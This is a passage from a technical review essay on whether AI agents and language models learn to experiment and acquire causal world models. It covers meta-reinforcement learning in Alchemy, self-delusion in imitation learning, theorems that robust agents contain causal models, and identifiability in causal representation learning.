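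The team trained the agent on a pool of 25 billion tasks, using an automatic curriculum that favoured tasks at the limit of its ability. On 1,000 new tasks, more trials improved its performance on more than 80%. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of lag. Networks whose memory used attention, which can look back at particular past moments, adapted in this world, but a plain recurrent network did not.

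The result is good evidence that agents can learn to experiment in complex environments, but weaker evidence that they learn causal reasoning. The agent usually saw the effect as soon as it brought two objects together, and it had no need to rule out a hidden common cause. The team describes the agent's exploration as driven by hypotheses, but bases this on watching it try different combinations. The agent also failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in training, so its abilities still depended on what its very large pool of training tasks contained.

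Researchers have since applied the same principle to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, three attempts at each task and let it write notes between them. Success in a later attempt also counted towards the reward for earlier ones, so the model could be rewarded for exploring early. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. These tasks reward gathering information, but they do not test whether the model can work out a causal graph.

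### Rewarding the experiment itself

Researchers can also reward an agent for the information it gathers rather than for points in a game. If they measure information by surprise, the agent can get stuck watching random noise, which always remains surprising. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded the agent for each observation according to how much the observation improved a second network's predictions of everything that followed. They tested this on a simplified symbolic version of Alchemy in which the agent could combine any stone with any potion at each step.

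Both rewards worked well when the results were reliable. When one kind of stone was made to give random results, the policy rewarded for surprise collected less useful data than a random policy, while the one rewarded for improved predictions did best. This extends the finding that agents can learn to choose informative experiments, because these agents had no quiz or score to show what the information was for.

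Elmoznino and colleagues also proved that if the outcome of one step affects the next, no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can measure the information gained without bias in every environment. Steps affect each other this way in the original Alchemy, because a potion changes the stone that the agent has to work with afterwards.

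## The view that causal strategies can be learned by watching others

Dasgupta and colleagues' agent learned by acting and collecting rewards. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, including Dasgupta, tested whether acting during training is necessary. They trained networks only to copy recordings of an expert. The networks could then run experiments on unfamiliar causal graphs and use the results, if they were allowed to intervene during testing.

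### Experiment first, then exploit

Suppose every recording shows an expert who first sets each variable once and observes what happens, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first step is the same for every causal graph, so a network that copies it will also carry it out on a new graph and get the information it needs to identify that graph. The network could then in principle choose the right action, even if it never acted during training, but only if it has learned a way of using results that also works for results unlike any in the recordings.

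To test this, Lampinen and colleagues used five variables, A to E, with a new graph in each episode. The agent had five steps to experiment, setting one variable to 4 or -4 in each. It then had to make a named variable as high as possible. The training recordings covered 1,277 graphs. D never affected E in any of them, even indirectly, though a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test graphs, the main causal path to E went through D, which was either the best variable to set or a step between that variable and E. The network received each variable through its own input, so its design did not build in the assumption that D could behave like the others.

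The agent earned close to the maximum reward on the test graphs. Simpler strategies can also earn a good deal, so the researchers compared its choices with four baselines:

- The value baseline repeats whichever experiment produced the highest value of the goal variable.
- The change baseline picks the experiment that moved the goal variable most, and reverses its sign if the goal variable fell.
- Two correlation baselines pick the variable with the steepest regression slope, one of them after controlling for the other variables.

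The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any baseline's.

The change baseline resembles the simple table of results that could explain why Dasgupta and colleagues' agent succeeded. It often fails here because the equations shrink negative totals to a fifth of their size. For example, suppose A affects E with weight 2, B affects E with weight 1, and everything else is at zero. If the agent's first experiment sets A to -4, E is -1.6, and if its second sets B to 4, E is 4. The value and change baselines would both set B to 4 again, but setting A to 4 would raise E to 8. When Lampinen and colleagues removed this shrinking, the baselines came closer to the expert and the agent was only somewhat better than they were. So the agent had learned more than how to look up past results, but part of what it learned may have been the typical shape of the equations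 rather than a way of representing graphs.

Agents did much worse at test time when they could only watch the undisturbed system during the first phase instead of experimenting on it. They also generalised less well when the recordings were less varied, with weaker results from 428 training graphs and poor results from 195.

In a second version, only five of the ten variables mattered in each episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. The agent did the same for sets of five that had never appeared together in training, so it had not just memorised fixed sequences of actions.

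### Learning with explanations

The researchers then used a world that the agent saw as pixels. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, without knowing which feature mattered. It could first use a wand to make an object unique in one feature and see whether picking it earned a reward. After three such trials, it had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different feature. The agent learned to do this from recordings and could handle new combinations of features. It learned much better when it also had to predict written explanations, such as a statement that shape was the relevant feature.

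Explanations helped even when the recordings could not show which feature determined the reward. In another experiment, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. When a different object was unique in each feature at test, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

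Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example games in which the relevant dimension was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla then played a game in which the third dimension was relevant, and it generalised to this dimension only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

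This is weaker evidence of learning to experiment than the ten-variable test. The expert in the examples always tried colour, shape and texture in that order, so Chinchilla could copy the order. When the expert instead stopped experimenting after finding the answer, none of the examples showed the expert testing texture, and Chinchilla did much worse on games about texture.

### Passive data and observational data

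Passive data need not be observational, because "passive" describes how the learner gets the data and "observational" describes how the data were produced. In the earlier example, X and Y correlate either because Z drives both or because X causes Y. If a person sets X by tossing a coin and writes down each result, a network that only reads these notes can tell the two models apart as well as the experimenter can. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule this out, because the notes record interventions.

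Lampinen and colleagues make this point against both Pearl's earlier argument and the causal parrots view. They write that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational", and that experimental results in a scientific paper do not become observational when somebody reads them. A language model could learn from accounts of people debugging programs, for example, both what those people found and how to investigate something new. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect further training on a model's own actions to produce more robust strategies.

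A recorded action is as good as an experiment only if the person who chose it did not use information missing from the record. Suppose the person in the example can see Z and always sets X equal to it. If Z causes Y and X has no effect on Y, Y will still be 1 in 90% of the rows with X = 1.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An earlier argument against learning to act by imitation rests on information of this kind. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A sequence model (a network that predicts the next item in a series) trained on recordings of the expert will predict that each box is equally likely to be opened, and that the opened box will contain the prize. Both predictions are right about the expert. But if the model picks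 a box by sampling from its own predictions, it will still predict the prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. It treats its own action as evidence about where the prize is, a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

Their second example shows how this can prevent learning. There are five slot machines. The best pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator starts with no idea which machine is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other given machine, change by a factor of

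(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.75) = 2.

The probability that machine 3 is the best therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a loss. If the imitator treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss counts as evidence, so the factor is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 and the probability falls to 1/13.

Doubling the odds would be correct for somebody watching the expert, who presumably has a reason to play a machine that has just lost, but the imitator has no such reason. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, the imitator played machine 3 nineteen times although machine 1 was the best. In all three runs that treated actions as interventions, the imitator was mostly playing machine 1 by the end.

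Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The learner acts during training, and at each step the expert says what they would have done. The learner adjusts its predictions towards the expert's choice, but the episode continues from the learner's own action. Its actions then carry no hidden information, so it learns not to treat them as evidence. The method requires an expert who is available during training. The researchers conclude that an agent with only recordings cannot in general learn to imitate the expert without assumptions about what the expert knew.

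### When the two results conflict

Let θ stand for the hidden fact, a for an action and o for its outcome. A model that treats a as evidence calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A model that treats a as an intervention leaves out the middle factor, P(a | θ). If the expert's choice does not depend on θ, this factor is the same for every θ and cancels out, so the two calculations agree.

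This is why Lampinen and colleagues' agents could succeed. Their expert experimented in a routine order, whatever the graph, and then acted on results that the learner could also see. In the ten-variable task, the learner also saw the cue that told the expert where to experiment. Ortega and colleagues say that self-delusion arises only when there are hidden confounders, and that it matters little when the observations are informative enough. The conflict is over how far Lampinen and colleagues' result extends. An expert who already knew the graph and went straight to the best action would give an imitator no experiments to copy, and the imitator could easily mistake its own guesses for knowledge.

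Imitation from recordings sometimes works even with a knowledgeable expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar five-armed game and varied the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback. Depending on these two numbers, the imitator either matched the expert in the long run or kept repeating its first choice, and a small change could switch the outcome. The calculation above shows why. If the best machine paid out with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.05, a loss would multiply the odds by 6 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.32, and the imitator would try another machine. Learners trained on the consequences of their own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

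Hidden information also affects language models, because people write about things that a model cannot see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell did. The paper reproduces the problem in a small network that learned to open padlocks from experts who knew the codes. The network had no access to the last five digits of a code, but it predicted that its attempts would succeed. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures marked, cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, rising from 16% to 17%.

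Douglas and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur without hidden information. In a game of three moves, playing diamonds every time always wins, and opening with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. All other sequences lose. Among random players who win, two thirds opened with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will usually open with a heart too. If it opened with a diamond instead, it would keep playing diamonds, as the winners did, and win every time. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this, because its policy approaches the best one.

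### Experts who never need to experiment

Counterfactual teaching prevents self-delusion, but it cannot teach a way of investigating that the expert never uses. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a related result for a student that learns from a teacher with extra information. At best, the student learns the teacher's average behavior across situations the student can't tell apart. If the teacher never checks its work in any of those situations, the student won't learn to check either.

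In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. A model with 7 billion weights used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer without a worked solution, but only 9 times when given one. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers, written either with or without a solution provided. The original model scored 55% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The score fell to 20% after training on the answers written with a solution, and to 51% after training on the unaided answers. The two sets of answers also differed greatly in length, which may explain part of the gap. Scores also fell when a teacher model given the solution commented on the student model's own attempts, as in counterfactual teaching.

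An informed teacher can still be useful if the history the student sees comes from somebody else. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a network to predict the best action from a record of other algorithms' interactions with a task. The network later explored new tasks without having been trained to explore. It in effect draws a guess in proportion to its current beliefs and acts on it, as Ortega and colleagues' imitator does once it treats its actions as interventions. Recordings can therefore be enough when they separate the informed choice from the history, but somebody has to know the best actions to label them.

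It is less clear whether today's language models treat their own words as actions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models trained further as assistants can recognise their own text. These models are much less uncertain about the next word after their own text than after other text, a difference they did not show before the further training. A model would need some ability like this to treat its own words as interventions. But greater confidence after its own words could also indicate self-delusion, and the experiments did not test which explanation was correct.

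### Learning from mixed records

Real text mixes reports of experiments with plain observations, and the two can point in opposite directions. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small networks to predict the effect of setting X from a few records of a system. They could not run experiments themselves. In the 50 test systems, a hidden common cause made X and Y correlate negatively although X raises Y. Xun counted how often each network gave a clear effect in the right direction:

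| Records supplied with the question | Right direction, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Experiments on X only | 41 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 |
| Observations only | 7 |

When Xun removed the observations from the mixed records at test time, the network trained on mixed records predicted the right direction in 7 of 9 systems. It had learned to use experiments but followed the correlation when the records contained both experiments and observations. For networks that saw only observations, more training questions about interventions made the predicted effects larger but did not correct their direction.

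The score of 41 is partly inflated, because X raised Y in all the training systems too. On textbook graphs where the effect was negative, the networks nearly always predicted a positive one. Xun therefore retrained them on both positive and negative effects. On systems like those in training, the network that saw only experiments could then infer the effect's direction from them, while the one that saw experiments mixed with observations predicted almost no effect. This supports Lampinen and colleagues' claim that a passive learner can use other people's experiments, but it also shows that observations in the same context can prevent this.

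Choosing the experiments may help as well. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) asked GPT-4o to work out the rules of three kinds of hidden system. The model did better when it chose the interventions itself than when it received a record of the same interventions. But it also wrote out its reasoning as it chose them, so the advantage may have come from the reasoning instead.

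## The view that capable agents must contain a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training.

The idea goes back to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that there is an optimal controller whose action depends in a fixed way on the state of the system. This dependence can be trivial. For example, a heater that is always on would qualify if staying on were optimal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats the newer theorems as developments of the same idea.

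### Low regret under many interventions

An agent's regret is the average reward of the best possible policy minus the average reward of the agent's own policy. If the best policy averages 0.50 and the agent's averages 0.45, the agent's regret is 0.05. A regret bound is a guarantee that regret stays below δ across a stated range of situations.

In the theorem, these situations are versions of one environment, each produced by a different intervention. An intervention can set a variable to a constant, add a fixed amount to it, or switch its value between 0 and 1. It can also be random, for example setting Y to 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaving it alone. Each intervention is a distribution shift, a change in the process that produces the data. The agent receives a description of the intervention and chooses a policy.

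The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many variables with finitely many values, and they include all common causes. The agent may see only some of them.
- The agent makes one decision, which affects its payoff but none of the variables that the payoff depends on. Forecasting the weather fits this description, but steering a robot does not.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the variables.
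- The regret bound holds for all such interventions on all the variables, for random mixtures of them, and when the agent loses some of its inputs.
- Whoever extracts the model knows which variables there are and how the payoff depends on them.

For almost every environment of this kind, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the payoff's spread but never its average, and so never affects the best decision. If the regret is small but nonzero, the policies determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. The approximate graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.

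Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy under any of these interventions and for any payoff that depends on the same variables.

### Reading a model from bets

Suppose an agent can bet on Y. It gains 1 if Y = 1, loses 1 if Y = 0 and gets nothing if it does not bet, so the best policy is to bet when the chance of Y = 1 is at least one half. The environment sets Y to 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves Y alone. Let p be the chance that Y is 1 when left alone. If we raise q from 0 and the agent starts betting at q = 0.2, then

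0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, so p = (0.5 - 0.2) / (1 - 0.2) = 0.375.

We can work out this probability from the agent's choices without ever observing Y.

Repeating the procedure with X held at a fixed value can reveal whether X causes Y. In the earlier table, X and Y agreed in 82% of cases, either because X causes Y or because a hidden Z causes both. If X causes Y, setting X to 0 gives Y a 0.18 chance of being 1, and the agent should start betting at q = 0.32/0.82, or about 0.39. If Z causes both, Y still has a 0.5 chance of being 1, and the agent can bet from q = 0. An agent that always bets well must therefore behave differently in these two environments, even though they produce identical observations.

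The general proof uses the same kind of switching point and works backwards from the payoff. It holds all variables but one at fixed values and finds the mixture of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. This mixture gives the probability of the remaining variable for those fixed values. If changing one of the fixed values changes this probability, there is an arrow between the two variables. The probabilities for the direct causes of the payoff are then used to calculate the probabilities for their own causes, and so on. Even the relations between variables that the agent never observes can be worked out from its choices in a single decision.

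With an imperfect agent, the procedure gives a range for p instead of an exact value. If its regret can be up to 0.1, the agent in the example can choose wrongly when the chance of Y = 1 is between 0.45 and 0.55. If it starts betting at q = 0.2, p must be between about 0.31 and 0.44. When the ranges for X = 0 and X = 1 overlap, the procedure leaves out the arrow from X to Y.

Richens and Everitt tested the extraction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They allowed a regret of up to 30% of the difference in average payoff between the agent's two decisions. The method still found the correct direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The decisions came from a program rather than a neural network. The program calculated the best decision and picked at random whenever the worse one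 was within the regret bound. The experiment shows that the extraction can work when an agent makes some mistakes, but it doesn't show that trained agents have low enough regret for it to work.

### One environment, many goals

Most agents' actions do affect their environment. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in this case too. They also give an algorithm that extracts the model from optimal policies, which they tested with one agent and with several.

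In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider a different kind of generality, in which the environment stays the same but the goal changes. A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ must achieve a goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's probability of success. For example, if the best agent succeeds with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72.

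The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent has at least two actions and never chooses at random. Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ for all goals of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1, its policy determines an estimate of p with an error of at most

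√(2p(1 - p) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ))).

The proof again gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose pressing a button starts a machine 30% of the time. The agent's first move commits it to a goal for 100 presses. If it moves left, it must try to have the machine start at most k times, and if it moves right, more than k times. The best agent moves right for every k up to 29 and left from k = 30, because 30 is the median number of starts. Its switching point therefore shows that the probability of a start is about 0.3. A less competent agent may switch further from the median, but its failure rate limits how far.

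A goal with 100 presses has a depth of 201. For p = 0.3, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must still have accurate information if it maintains this level on very long goals. With 1,000 presses, for example, the machine has less than a one in a thousand chance of starting at most 250 times, so an agent that chose that option would fall below even a tenth of the best possible performance. The bound is less demanding for rare events, where a small error can still be large relative to p, so the agent need not have learned about very unlikely outcomes.

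The result does not apply to agents that are optimal only for outcomes one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy puts no limit on any of the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the outcome. If it presses the left button to open a door, the left and right buttons might work 90% and 80% of the time, or 2% and 1%, or equally often. Longer goals reveal more because they make the agent judge whether an action will succeed more or less often than a given number of times, not just which action is more likely to succeed.

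To test the extraction, Richens and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and extracted a model from each agent's choices. At a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method worked because they did well on average. However, each agent had built an explicit model from its data and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to exist, but not that an agent without an explicit model has an implicit one.

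### What transition probabilities reveal about causes

The probabilities in this theorem describe what happens after the agent acts. They are interventional if there is no hidden confounder, because choosing an action is then equivalent to setting it from outside. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) states this condition and proves that, when it holds, a policy with low regret must encode approximate answers to interventional questions about the agent's own actions.

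This is less than a full causal model. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the next step. The lamp might set off the buzzer, or the button might set off both. If the agent cannot affect the lamp alone, the transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and it can plan perfectly without knowing which is true. The difference matters once somebody removes the bulb, the kind of change the 2024 theorem covers. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

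Nayebi proves that the answers to counterfactual questions also remain undetermined in general, consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The exception is an environment without randomness, where knowing the result of each action in each state is enough to answer them.

### Random choices and partial information

The 2025 theorem excludes agents that choose at random, as many trained agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to them, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could qualify by tossing a coin. In the machine example, the chances of the two options add up to 1, so an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them, then carries out its choice as well as possible, will succeed at least half as often as the best agent. But we can learn nothing about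 the machine from its first move. The error again shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer if the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences of steps.

Nayebi replaces the bound on regret for every goal with a bound on the average regret over a set of test goals. This is more realistic, since an agent can be good overall and very bad at a few tasks, but it weakens the conclusion. Longer goals could make the error arbitrarily small in the earlier theorem, whereas part of Nayebi's error bound depends only on the average regret. If the average regret is 0.1, Nayebi's theorem never guarantees an average error below 0.1, however long the goals are.

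Both papers also cover agents that see only part of the environment. According to Nayebi, Cifuentes's version still uses goals about the full state. When neither the observations nor the goals reveal the full state, different hidden processes can look the same to the agent, and we can no longer tell from low regret which one is real. Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must still distinguish histories that have different predictions for the test goals. It doesn't have to make distinctions that the goals never test.

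### Where the information comes from

The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the agent in the 2024 theorem learns about each intervention directly, while a real agent has to detect changes with its senses. Richens and Everitt answer that knowing about the change only makes the task easier. An agent that can do the task without this information could also receive it and ignore it, so the theorem applies to that agent too.

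The answer is logically sound, but it may mean that the theorem applies to few agents. In the betting example, the agent sees none of the variables, so unless it is told q, it must make the same choice at q = 0, where it should not bet, and at q = 1, where it should. It cannot have low regret in both cases, however much it knows about causes.

The formal result is also limited to the policy an agent ends up with after each shift, and doesn't cover how the agent arrived at it. Richens and Everitt's examples include a doctor who adapts to a changed group of patients by trial and error. An agent that tried both decisions after every change and kept the better one would also reveal the whole causal model to someone who recorded its final choices. But the agent might have known nothing about causes beforehand, because the information came from its experience after each change. The theorem is therefore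 evidence about what an agent has already learned only if the agent adapts without new data, which is the case Richens and Everitt emphasise.

### Behaviour and internal structure

The forum post also argues that "world model" is a misleading term for what the theorem establishes. It compares the result to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about choices between gambles. If someone's choices are consistent enough, an observer can work out a utility function from them, even if the person never calculates utilities. Similarly, an observer can work out a causal model from an agent's decisions even if no part of the agent represents one.

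Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. A table listing the right decision for each intervention would meet this standard. So would the kind of table that could explain much of the success of Dasgupta and colleagues' agent, if it covered enough interventions. But such tables quickly become impractical. With 30 yes-or-no variables, each of which can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, there are about 200 trillion combinations. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to store something more compact, but the theorems do not limit the agent's size, so they do not prove that it does. Looking for a more compact structure requires examining the network itself, not just its choices.

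Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the environment, their method recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. In the betting example, 0.375 would then be the chance that the agent's choices imply, which may not be the true chance. Richens and colleagues suggest using such methods to check the plans of agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do.

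### Whether training produces such agents

Richens and Everitt acknowledge that rewarding an agent for robust decisions does not guarantee that it will learn to make them. If the agent's training data and assumptions do not determine the causal model, it cannot learn that model, and so it cannot have low regret under all the interventions.

For example, suppose an agent learns only from the earlier table of X and Y. It then has to decide whether to bet on Y = 1 after an intervention sets X to 0 and, with probability 0.2, sets Y to 1. If Z causes both variables, the chance of Y = 1 is 0.6 and the agent should bet. If X causes Y, the chance is 0.344 and it should not. The agent has the same data in both cases, so it must follow the same policy. Even if it randomises optimally, its regret will be at least 0.12 in one of the two environments. The theorem therefore agrees with the causal hierarchy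 theorem.

Low regret under every intervention is such a strong condition that assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Richens and colleagues themselves write that assuming it is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". The 2024 theorem adds that one decision is enough to reveal the whole model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the model, but they do not prove how much.

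Poor performance does not prove that an agent lacks a causal model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned an accurate model and still fail because it plans badly. DeepMind's agent in Alchemy, by contrast, failed because it had not learned to infer the chemistry. The theorems do not distinguish between these failures, because they apply only to agents that succeed.

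## The view that causal variables cannot be learned without the right data or assumptions

Richens and Everitt's procedure for inferring a causal model from an agent's choices starts from a list of the variables. Dasgupta and colleagues' agent also received its variables, each as a single number. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, so it has to identify the lamp, ball and switch in a scene before it can learn which of them affects which.

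In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) define causal representation learning as the search for high-level causal variables in low-level data. They consider it a central problem for AI because most research on causality takes the variables as given. Deciding what to measure requires much prior knowledge, and the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible. They hope that a network whose separate parts correspond to separate physical mechanisms may be able to reuse most of those parts in a new environment and relearn only the few mechanisms that differ.

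In the usual formal version, a few latent variables z, which nobody observes directly, determine each observation x through a mixing function f, so x = f(z). For a picture, z might contain the lamp's brightness and the ball's height, and f would turn them into pixels. The network receives only x and has to recover z and any causal arrows among the latent variables. The skeptical view is that it cannot do so without suitable interventions or strong assumptions, however many pictures it is trained on.

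### Rotating the variables

Suppose the lamp's brightness z₁ and the ball's height z₂ are independent, and both have a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ - z₁)/√2.

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 - 1)/2 = 0, so these normal variables are independent. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one. Since we can calculate z from u, a network that stores u can reproduce every picture just as accurately. Any other angle would work too, so we can't identify the true pair, however many pictures we have. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use this argument to show why a model can fit its data perfectly and still have the wrong latent variables.

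The difference matters when someone intervenes. Turning up the lamp changes only one of the z variables, z₁, but it changes both u₁ and u₂. A network that stores u has no single number for the lamp, and changing u₁ alone would require adjusting the lamp and the ball together.

The problem does not arise when the mixing function is linear and the variables are independent and not normally distributed, but it does when the mixing is nonlinear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many alternative sets of variables with the same distribution in which every new variable depends on every old one.

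For example, we can start with two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, convert each to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The two new variables are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. But if the first original variable falls from 0.84 to 0.50 while the second stays at 0.50, both new variables change, from (0.76, 0.24) to (0.50, 0.50).

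Causal arrows between the latent variables add to the ambiguity. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that a model could replace these variables with their independent noise terms, which have no arrows between them, and describe the data equally well.

### Twelve thousand models

The theorem is about arbitrary mixing functions, so real pictures might still have structure that suitable methods could exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods meant to do this. All six used variational autoencoders, networks that compress each picture into a few numbers and redraw it from them. Each method added a different penalty to make the numbers independent. They trained every method on seven sets of simple pictures at six penalty strengths, and repeated each combination with 50 random seeds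 (which fix the random choices in training), for a total of more than 12,000 models. They then scored how well each model separated the true factors, such as an object's shape and position.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Some models scored well, but, consistent with the theorem, the researchers found no reliable way to pick them out without knowing the true factors. When they took the settings that had scored best on one set of pictures and used them on another, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 59% of trials.

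### Up to permutation and rescaling

Even ideal data can't determine the order of the latent variables or their units, such as whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Researchers therefore usually count the variables as identified if every solution that fits the data matches the truth "up to permutation and rescaling", meaning that it differs only in the order of the variables and the scale of each one. In nonlinear models, the rescaling can be any smooth, reversible function of a single variable, so a network may store the cube of the lamp's brightness but not a mixture of brightness and height. If there are causal arrows, they must connect the same variables after the reordering.

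Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventions cannot remove this remaining ambiguity. For any intervention on the true variables, an intervention on the same number of reordered and rescaled variables would produce the same observations. We therefore can't predict an intervention's outcome in the original units, but a standard measure of each arrow's strength is the same in all equivalent solutions.

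### Data from several contexts

One way to identify latent variables is to record something else with each observation, such as a class label or the time. Suppose that in the evening the lamp's brightness has variance 4 instead of 1, while the ball's height still has variance 1. The covariance of the rotated variables is then (1 - 4)/2 = -1.5, so they are no longer independent. If we assume the true variables are independent at every time of day, we can rule out the rotation.

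Khemakhem and colleagues prove a general version of this for nonlinear mixing. They assume that the latent variables are independent within each context, their distributions come from a broad standard family, different latent values give different observations, and any noise is additive. If each of n latent variables has k parameters that can change, the method needs nk + 1 contexts that differ enough. Two normal variables with changing means and variances need five contexts, and ten such variables need 21. Under some further smoothness conditions, the method then identifies the variables up to permutation and rescaling.

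If the variables are normal and only their means change, however, the rotated variables stay independent in every context, and the original problem remains. The theorem also applies only when the latent variables don't affect one another within a context, so it can be used to recover the variables but not a causal graph over them. In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 contexts, the recovered variables had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that ignored the context failed.

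### Pictures before and after a change

Another approach uses pairs of pictures, taken before and after an intervention. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove that such pairs can identify both the latent variables and their causal graph, up to permutation and rescaling. The learner does not need to know which variable was intervened on. But each intervention must directly target at most one variable and cut it off completely from its causes, and the data must include interventions on every variable. The variables must also be continuous, and any noise the intervention does not affect must be the same in both pictures.

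The pairs are so informative because of the last condition. If somebody intervenes on the lamp, anything that depends on the lamp may also change, but only the lamp's own noise term is different. In a rotated description, several noise terms would have to change at once. The condition is hard to meet because it amounts to replaying the same moment with one thing altered. Brehmer and colleagues doubt that ordinary video would satisfy it exactly.

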